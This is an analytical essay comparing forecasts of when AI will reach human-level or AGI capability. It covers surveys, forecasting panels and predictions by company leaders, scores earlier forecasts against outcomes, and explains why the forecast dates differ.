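AI systems' forecasting skill also may not extend to every kind of question. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on short-range questions, for the first time. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The researchers expect gradual improvement and don't yet know how well current systems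 do. Human forecasters may also be less accurate on unusual questions. LEAP's 2050 answers one such question, which asked for a conditional date for a future agreement about an unprecedented technology.

The superforecasters' forecast of 2047 therefore deserves less weight than the name "superforecaster" suggests. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened and to avoid extreme probabilities, which helps them resist persuasive stories about next year. But with AGI, the result depends almost entirely on which past events they count as similar. Comparing it to electricity, which took decades to change factories, gives a late date, while comparing it to the last three years of AI progress gives an early one. A forecaster's record on elections or oil prices doesn't show which comparison is right.

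## What company leaders and individual researchers predict

Most of the forecasts that made 2027 and 2028 prominent come from individuals, many of whom run or co-founded AI companies. They seldom publish a method, so readers have to judge the forecasts by their wording, the reasons given and the speaker's position. The table converts phrases such as "in two to three years" into dates.

| Forecaster | Said in | What AI will do | When |
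|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2025 | Be better than almost all people at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Match Nobel prize-winners in most fields ("powerful AI") | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | Reach AGI | Around 2035 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Handle most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 |
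| Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft | February 2026 | Reach human level on most professional tasks | February to August 2027 |
| Gary Marcus | Mid-2026 | Reach AGI | Not this decade |
| Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | Reach AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Reach minimal AGI (65% chance) | Before 2028 |

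Suleyman's forecast is one of the earliest, and its wording is the closest to the typical-adult threshold because it concerns human-level work on ordinary professional tasks. In October 2026, with ten months of the forecast period left, Hong still found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Anthropic's forecast combined one of the highest standards with one of the earliest dates. Amodei made two forecasts of his own at the World Economic Forum in Davos, one about almost all tasks (The Free Press Journal, 2026) and one about software engineering (Observer, *Revisiting the AGI Timeline*, 2026). These concern different events, since an AI could fulfil the second forecast and still be unable to do a bookkeeper's job.

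OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target can differ from what it expects. When OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, announced the target in October 2025, he said the company might fail completely.

### "AGI 2027"

Benaich edits an annual survey of the field. His forecast, the last of nine in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), reads only "AGI 2027." According to Lee, the only explanation on the report's website is that AI is advancing very quickly.

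Elsewhere, Benaich gives evidence that AI is progressing quickly. Lee cites his figures showing that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion in late summer. Benaich (2026) also reports in *The State of AI Report 2026* that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of Anthropic's measured model research in August, up from under 1% in February. But he writes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement, and that he still wants to see agents learn which experiments are worth running. Lee accepts that progress is fast but objects that nothing connects this speed to AGI.

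Lee also considers two defences of the forecast. It may be more a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, and any definition of AGI would have largely decided the answer. Both are reasonable, but they mean that "AGI 2027" provides almost no information about paid work. A more useful forecast on the same list is that, within a year, an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. That would be direct evidence of learning on the job, although Lee expects the forecast to be hard to judge because companies measure failure differently.

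### Legg's forecast since 2009

At the end of 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean of his probability distribution (Legg, 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*). He was 90% sure that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

He reasoned that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, because he expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The remaining obstacle was the algorithms, and findings from neuroscience made him optimistic about them. Researchers had found that the brain uses reinforcement learning, a method AI researchers already knew, which suggested that it could be part of a working design. The cortex was harder to understand, but he guessed that new kinds of neural network could fill its role within ten years.

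People often describe Legg as having given even odds by 2028 for more than a decade. This is nearly right, but his 2028 was originally a mean, and a few very late possibilities pull a mean beyond the median. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and specified its shape as log-normal, a curve that rises quickly and falls slowly. For such a curve, measured in years of waiting,

median = (mode × mean²)^(1/3)

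The mode was then about 13 years away and the mean about 16, so the median fell at the end of 2026, 14.9 years away.

If nothing else changed, each year that passed without AGI should have lowered the odds of reaching it by 2028. By December 2025, the 2011 curve gave about a 36% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, once the years already past are excluded. Legg said 50%, so he had become more optimistic even though his forecast year was still 2028. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, because minimal AGI could be easier to reach than what he had in mind in 2009.

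In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done. Ten weeks later, on 25 November, he raised the figure to 65% "before 2028". Taken literally, the new wording may also have moved the deadline a year earlier, since "by 2028" can include 2028 itself. The 2011 curve would have given about 15% for the same period.

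### Hassabis's changing dates

Hassabis recently gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. His forecast dates have moved much more than Legg's, both earlier and later.

| When he spoke | His estimate | Years it implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to 2035 |
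| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | About 2030 | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to 2029 |

The first estimate is from Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, and the second is from Tom's Guide. Marcus (2026) compares the next two in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* to show how quickly Hassabis had changed his mind. The last is from a Wall Street Journal profile that Mint reprinted as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

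"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis says in the profile. His estimates did move nearer during 2026, but the October range lies entirely within the one he gave in January 2025. He had become more cautious in between. The profile also says his estimate earlier in 2026 was three to five years, which doesn't match what he said at Davos in January, so the Free Press Journal calls the history disputed. The profile is probably referring to the spring, when three to five years would have meant roughly 2029 to 2031.

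His definition of AGI may also have changed. At Davos he required the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart, as well as physical intelligence, including the bodily control of elite athletes, which he thought robots were still a long way from matching. Mint describes his AGI only as having the full cognitive range of the human brain. If he no longer counts physical skill, his forecast moved from 2031–2036 to 2028–2029 partly because his definition became easier to meet.

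The missing abilities are another problem for Hassabis's October date. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he leaned towards thinking that AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning (learning from experience after training), memory and long-term planning. In April he still listed continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide, which attributes his growing confidence partly to progress in agents. But better agents can finish more tasks without learning anything lasting from them. For his date to be right, someone must solve continual learning in the next two or three years, or it must matter less than he thought.

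### Reasons for later dates

Karpathy sees the same gap but expects it to take much longer to close. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thinks agents cannot yet work as employees, partly because they do not retain what people tell them. A new bookkeeper learns in her first month which supplier always sends invoices late, but an agent would need someone to write that down and would have to reread the note every time.

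Karpathy also argues that reliability improves slowly. He used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, a field where impressive demonstrations came decades before driverless cars. In his experience, going from 90% success to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. If the bookkeeper's month again consists of twenty independent tasks, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks gets through about one month in eight without a failure. At 99% it gets through about four in five, and at 99.9% nearly all of them. If each step took two years, an agent that succeeds at 90% of her tasks today would need four years to reach 99.9%.

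That argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous and nobody can catch them in time, as in driving. Someone can often check office work before it goes out, and the typical-adult threshold requires only the reliability of a typical worker. Karpathy himself helped automate some research in 2026. Benaich describes Karpathy's program autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code for training a model, runs five-minute experiments and keeps the improvements, working overnight on a single chip. Each experiment is short and the computer can score it, so the program avoids both of the weaknesses Karpathy had described.

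Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not give them a working model of the physical world to plan with. He still held this view in September 2026, and is developing systems that learn such a model. Hassabis, by contrast, told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of AGI and unsure only whether other components would be needed.

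Ben Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, agrees that scaling up language models probably won't be enough, yet in an article for IT Brief UK his best guess for the breakthrough is 2027 or 2028. He expects it to come from other designs, such as his own team's project, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning. His date depends on an approach with far less trend data behind it than language models have.

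LeCun's argument could also be right about human-level intelligence without applying to office work. A bookkeeper makes little use of a model of the physical world. She does need to plan and notice when something makes no sense, so the argument would apply to her job only if language models can't learn those skills from text and practice.

Marcus is the firmest of the three about dates. He writes that AGI isn't close and won't arrive this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos. He also shares the definition Hassabis used there, under which an AI that handled every ordinary office job would still fall short if it could not produce a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. Marcus could therefore be right about AGI even if AI reaches the typical-adult threshold in 2028. His older complaint that AI is unreliable is more relevant to paid work.

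In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus welcomed a more realistic mood in the field, where people no longer assumed that "AGI is nigh". That was a fair description of 2025, but the mood didn't last.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks individuals' median dates for when machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It covers people who have published at least two precise forecasts, including Amodei, Hassabis, Cotra, Todd, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Erdil. This threshold is close to the typical-adult one, but harder to meet because machines must beat people on all three measures.

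Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new forecast moved their date earlier. Hassabis followed the same pattern in his interviews with a short delay, since he still said five to ten years in January.

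FutureSearch says that some of these people use definitions that only roughly match its own, and it rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so the direction in which a forecast moved is more reliable than its exact date. The chart also doesn't show changes of mind by people who published nothing new in early 2026.

These forecasters read one another and react to the same few models, so their changes don't amount to a dozen independent opinions. FutureSearch links the first shift to ChatGPT, the later dates to a period dominated by xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini, and the return to earlier dates to Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic's results moved everyone's forecasts in early 2026, a disappointing year there could move them all back to later dates.

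FutureSearch also points out that a forecaster who can predict which way she will change her mind should change it now. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that in six months she will put AGI by 2030 at 60%, and a 20% chance that she will put it at 40%. Her forecast today should be the average, 56%. The post's author admits to having a good idea which way the next update will go. If many forecasters felt the same in April, the dates they published were already later than they really expected.

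### What insiders know and what they gain

People at the leading companies work with models that outsiders can't use, such as the three that METR found at Anthropic. They also see internal test results, failed experiments and plans for computing power. This should make them better at predicting the next year, but it helps less with 2029 because nobody has built that year's models yet.

Legg and Hassabis both have access to Google DeepMind's internal results, but by October 2026 their forecasts differed by several years. In December 2025 the forecasts had been compatible. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so minimal AGI in 2028 would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, within Hassabis's range. Legg kept to his forecast in September 2026, but by October Hassabis had moved his to 2028 or 2029.

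Early dates also help AI companies commercially, because an investor who expects AGI in two years will pay more for a share in a company that might build it, and a researcher may prefer to work there. Benaich discloses that he has invested in AI companies since 2013. When Kantrowitz told Hassabis at Davos that Altman wanted everyone to agree that AGI had already gone by, Hassabis replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term". Outsiders can rarely check such claims, and even METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic.

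Commercial interest can't explain every early forecast, though, because Legg chose his dates before he had a company to promote. His case points to a different bias, since people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to found or join an AGI company. When a commenter on his 2009 post asked why other experts disagreed with him, Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates. He added that this was "quite likely a selection bias". The same bias would affect a poll of a modern AI company's staff, even if nobody exaggerated.

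Calls to slow down also count against the charge that these forecasts are only meant to raise share prices, since someone with that aim would have little reason to ask for fewer releases. CNA reports that by September 2026 Amodei wanted companies to slow, but not pause, the release of their most advanced models, and that Legg called the idea "worth considering". Employees of AI companies have made similar appeals, and several companies paused training or delayed products during 2026, which costs money. Appeals from staff are more convincing than those from executives, because a slowdown could protect a leading company from competitors, while an employee who resigns over the issue usually gives up shares.

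But insiders can be sincere and still be wrong, and anyone who wants governments to act has a reason to name an early date. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. The appeals are therefore good evidence that many insiders believe what they say, but much weaker evidence that the dates are correct.

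Allowing for some delay in company leaders' forecasts may be more sensible than dismissing them altogether. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that over the previous year and a half, it would have worked well to read a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months. If the same factor of one to three applied to longer forecasts, Suleyman's date for most professional tasks would fall between February 2027 and August 2030, and Hassabis's date for AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. Todd derived his rule from short-term predictions, and nobody has yet been able to test it over five or ten years.

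## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI for 2030, but many narrower forecasts have reached their target dates, including those about test scores, company revenue, the use of AI at work, and jobs. Todd reviewed them in October 2026, covering the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated the pace of progress. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd is on the LEAP panel and graded his own forecasts along with the others.

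### Test scores and revenue

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
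| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts of test scores were far too low, although he had predicted higher scores than most of the panel. His other three formal forecasts were within the ranges he gave. One of them, $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

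He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a model improves steadily, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) tend to grow by a constant factor. Doubling the odds raises a score of 2% to 4%, 10% to 18%, and 40% to 57%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two each time will soon forecast far too low.

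Some of these misses are less impressive than they look. LiveCodeBench Pro's hard set had only 15 problems when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about it in late 2025. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026, and GPT-5.2 soon solved five problems, or 33%. (Todd's higher figure may come from a different set, since the site changes its problems.) A commenter pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI could already solve. METR published Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon only three days before the panel's spring survey closed, so many members probably didn't know about it when they answered.

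Still, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress for years. In the 2022 tournament, participants underestimated how well language models would do on three well-known tests, and superforecasters underestimated them the most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

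People who already expected fast progress did much better. Epoch AI scored 421 forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, on five tests for 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and for METR's AI research tasks. It was too low for cybersecurity and computer use, and too high for the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

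Even this group badly underestimated revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and they reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

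### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The forecasts for mathematics had the latest dates. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize problems. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would need 27 years to solve a problem of that kind, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that the median forecast in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. That is twelve years later than the same survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do mathematics too.

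In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon make this kind of progress. Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Between September and November 2026, AI companies and their staff announced results on three of the seven problems.

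| Result | Announced by | Checks by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes: the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time | OpenAI, 8 September | The computer-checked proof differs from the written one |
| Yang–Mills: a theory used throughout particle physics is mathematically sound (half of the problem) | OpenAI, 26 October | Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November |
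| Riemann hypothesis: a claim about how prime numbers are distributed | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, 20 November | Specialists certified the computer-checked proof on 21 November |
| Navier–Stokes: breakdown without any outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | No outside check reported |

All four rely on Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program checks each proof and rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before. People then have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file matches the original problem.

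The Riemann proof has passed the most thorough checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people compiled its 17 million lines without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and several independently written checkers accepted it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times he was 98 or 99% certain it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

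The others are less settled. OpenAI published its first Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and as a paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the two versions do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills result do not claim to fully understand its 1,147-page written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. The other half of that problem, the "mass gap", remains open.

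Unless all these checks have missed something, the forecast of 2054 was almost thirty years too late. The wording of the question matters a little, because Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and Claude supplied key steps. That clearly satisfies LEAP's question about substantial help but might not count as AI solving the problem alone. OpenAI, by contrast, credits its Navier–Stokes proof to an internal AI system.

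The success may not carry over to other work. An AI working in Lean can safely try thousands of flawed arguments because the checker rejects them. A bookkeeper who sends a flawed reminder to a supplier can't take it back, and no program can check whether a vague expense claim is honest. Progress is uneven within mathematics too. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that a solution to the mass gap is probably "pretty far off", because no one has laid the groundwork for it, as an earlier researcher had for the first half of the problem.

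### How fast events are following AI 2027

*AI 2027* included numerical predictions for particular months, so its creators can measure how closely events have followed it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The simplest measure of pace is the time the scenario allowed for some progress divided by the time it really took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI's reached that level in October, after six months, so the pace was 2/6, or about a third. Counting from the beginning or end of each month could put it anywhere from roughly 30% to 50%.

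The overall figure depends on how one combines the measures. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power. To keep that category from dominating, the AI Futures Project preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%.

The scores also depend on the starting point. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's creators explained that the group had mostly changed its mind about the starting level. It now thought AI had been helping less in April 2025 than it had assumed, and had only just reached the assumed level by the end of the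 year. METR's later findings at Anthropic, from November, imply that the research speed-up is now ahead of the scenario, which reaches the same level five months later.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may have come from the group no longer counting some older predictions, such as a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best model had 74.5%. But revenue did exceed the scenario's forecast. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

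Some of the scenario's other predictions failed. China has not visibly merged its leading AI projects, and in one survey the public was no more concerned about AI than before. The scenario predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but at the end of 2025 the top companies were at most two months apart.

In the scenario, AI automates all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. These dates assume that progress stays at the same percentage of the scenario's pace, which the group doubted early in 2026. It expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the date at a 65% pace from late 2027 to mid-2028.

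Events have moved more slowly than in the scenario but faster than its main forecasters expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. If coding were fully automated in mid-2028, progress would have run at about 54% of the scenario's pace, and if in mid-2030, at about 33%. Both are slower than the 70% to 90% seen so far.

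### Predictions that came too early

Prominent individuals have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, grades what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, it had settled five of the eleven predictions it covers and marked four of those five as missed. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems in July 2025.

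The Ledger is a small site that collects attention-getting predictions, so it ends up with bold ones. It also marks a prediction as missed whether it comes true three months late or never. Todd measures how late events are, so he can find that company leaders were only slightly too early even though the Ledger marks most of their predictions as missed.

The oldest of the four missed forecasts is from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger counts this as met only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is a shortage. Hinton's advice was clearly wrong, but he based it on a prediction about AI's ability, which the number of radiologists does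 not measure. Even if a program read scans better than radiologists, hospitals could still need them for the rest of the job.

Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and whether he was right depends on whose code he meant. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. If that is accurate, the prediction came true at Anthropic on time or very nearly. The Ledger's verdict makes more sense for programmers in general. Even at Anthropic, AI may not have taken over the engineers' jobs, because people could still be deciding what the code should do and checking the result.

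Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 is vaguer still. The AI Futures Project noted in its grading that general-purpose assistants struggled to find users that year. But Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year by September, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Altman was right about one occupation if a tool that programmers use every day counts as having joined the workforce. Epoch AI's tests suggest that his prediction had still not come true in late 2026 if an agent must hold down a job as an employee does.

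Musk made the forecast with the least room for error, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. By then AI could beat nearly everyone at competition mathematics, but it still could not learn a job from experience as a new employee does, so the forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading of "smarter than any human."

Anthropic's forecast of AI at the level of Nobel prize-winners by late 2026 or early 2027 will probably turn out wrong too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, and said it would have been better if the company had defined the event more precisely and made some intermediate predictions. The essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027 and included intermediate predictions. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged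 three of eight predictions to be on track in June and one, that open-source models would fade, to be clearly wrong. The other four were undecided or too early to grade.

### Jobs and economic output

Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. A study for the funder Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on tests but overestimated most other indicators, though they overestimated economic ones by less.

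AI companies' revenue seems to be an exception among economic quantities, because nearly everyone underestimated it. This is compatible with the other economic results because the revenue is still small compared with the whole economy. Annual sales of $100 billion are about a third of 1% of an American GDP of roughly $30 trillion. Similarly, if AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks and saved a third of the time on each, it would save about 2% of working time, which is too little to distinguish from the economy's normal fluctuations.

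The effects on particular groups may be larger. Observer reports that unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall, and that the payments company Block cut 40% of its staff, citing AI. Graduates may also struggle to find work because firms are hiring less for other reasons, and a company that wants to cut staff may find AI a convenient explanation.

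The correct forecasts of small effects do not show whose view of AI was right. Forecasters would have predicted little change by 2026 whether they thought that AI would remain unable to do most jobs or that it would improve quickly but firms would take years to adopt it.

### Should the dates for paid work move earlier?

AI has improved on tests faster than most forecasts predicted, while its effect on the economy has been about as small as people expected. The typical-adult threshold falls between test performance and economic effect, because it requires AI to be able to do real work but doesn't require firms to use it.

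Suppose a forecaster in late 2025 expected AI to reach a certain test score in twelve months and the typical-adult threshold in ten years. AI then reached the score in eight months. If AI has simply gained a four-month head start, she should move her date for the threshold four months earlier. If all progress is 1.5 times as fast as she thought and will remain so, the ten years shrink to six years and eight months. If the test has nothing to do with the abilities that AI still lacks, she should not move her date at all. She cannot tell which of these is true from the missed forecast alone.

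The misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share a cause. A computer can score the results of FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, and the same few models set the records on all three. Todd traces much of his own error to a single question, whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. A forecaster who has since adopted that trend has already corrected for the old misses, so moving her date again because of them would count the same evidence twice. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he made that correction at the end of 2025.

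LEAP's experts, whose median for AGI was 2050, expected a programming score for 2026 that AI had already passed in 2025. They should probably move their date earlier. If they were thinking mainly of work that no test covers, they should move it by less than the test scores alone would suggest. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were roughly right about the scores for 2025, so they have no such reason to change their date. Anyone who expected AI to match Nobel prize-winners by early 2027 should move their date later.

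Scored forecasts about ordinary paid work would be more informative, but there are hardly any. Anson Ho made some of the first in February, when he gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing each of three tasks from his job by the end of 2026. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 23%, so a single success this month would not show that he was too pessimistic.

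## Why the dates differ so much

Some published forecasts differ in only one respect, such as the definition of the event or the assumed pace of progress. The gap between their dates is a rough measure of how much that difference matters.

### How many years each reason moves the date

The table ranks the reasons by the size of the gap. The figures come from the surveys, panels and models in earlier sections.

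| What changes | Arithmetic | Gap | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every occupation instead of every task (AI Impacts, 2024) | 2098 − 2042 | 56 years | Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science continues undisturbed. The other group had just thought about hard occupations. |
| Asking in 2016 instead of 2024 (AI Impacts, every task) | 2061 − 2042 | 19 years | Different researchers answered, from a wider range of venues. |
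| Asking for probabilities instead of years (AI Impacts, 2023) | 2057 − 2040 | 17 years | Nothing important |
| Counting the chance that AGI never arrives this century (LEAP experts) | 2057 − 2050 | 7 years | The 2057 figure is approximate. |
| Equal doublings instead of each taking 10% less time (*AI 2027*'s time-horizon method) | 16.3 × 4.5 = 73 months, against 37 | 3 years | Nothing |
| Experts instead of superforecasters (LEAP) | 2050 − 2047 | 3 years | The groups differ in both knowledge and forecasting record. |
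| Doubling every 7 months instead of 4, for a work-year task | 7.4 × 3 months | 22 months | Nothing |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2.5 doublings × 4 or 7 months | 10 to 18 months | The 2.5 comes from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. |
| A required horizon of 125 years instead of one (AI Futures Project) | December 2029 − October 2028 | 14 months | Nothing |
| Median instead of most likely year (Kokotajlo, April 2025) | 2028 − 2027 | 1 year | Both are rounded to whole years. |
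| Doubling every 7 months instead of 4, for a work-month task | 3.8 × 3 months | 11 months | Nothing |

The pair for the median and the most likely year comes from Astral Codex Ten.

The largest gap, between the dates for tasks and for occupations, is better evidence about surveys than about AI, because machines that could do every task could also do nearly every job. If one journalist quotes the date for occupations and another quotes the date for tasks, they will report forecasts two generations apart from the same survey.

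The year in which a survey was taken matters more than the 19-year difference in dates suggests. The two surveys were eight years apart, so the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND Corporation's April 2026 review of the field, cites an older analysis of 95 predictions by Armstrong and Sotala, who found that forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they made the forecast. The waits in the last two AI Impacts surveys, 24 and 18 years, both fall in that range. Researchers may have stopped thinking of human-level AI as remote and started giving the conventional answer of a couple of decades. If the wait in the next survey is well below 15 years, that explanation will be much less plausible.

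The ranking of these causes also depends on how distant the events are. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven multiplies any wait by 1.75, which adds 11 months to a wait of 15 months but would add 15 years to a wait of 20 years. In proportional terms, the difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations is still the largest, at a factor of about four. The form of the question and the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last each change the wait by a factor of two, so the pace of progress matters nearly as much as either.

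The reasons for the differences interact, so their effects can't just be added up. For example, a forecaster who extends METR's trend to tasks that take a person a year of work gets mid-2028 if the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months and a 50% success rate is enough. The date becomes autumn 2031 if the length doubles every seven months and the required success rate is 80%. Together, these two choices move the date by just over three years, enough to explain most of the spread among people who trust the trend, but not why LEAP's experts expect AGI around 2050.

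### Causes that no pair isolates

**Physical work.** AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, while LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AI that can do desk work. Including physical work should make a forecast later, since robots lag behind software, so differences between the groups and the questions must outweigh that effect here. On Metaculus, the AGI question that requires a robot to assemble a model car has a median about four years later than the one that doesn't, but its other tests are also harder. The robot requirement probably accounts for some of that gap, but no published forecast shows how much.

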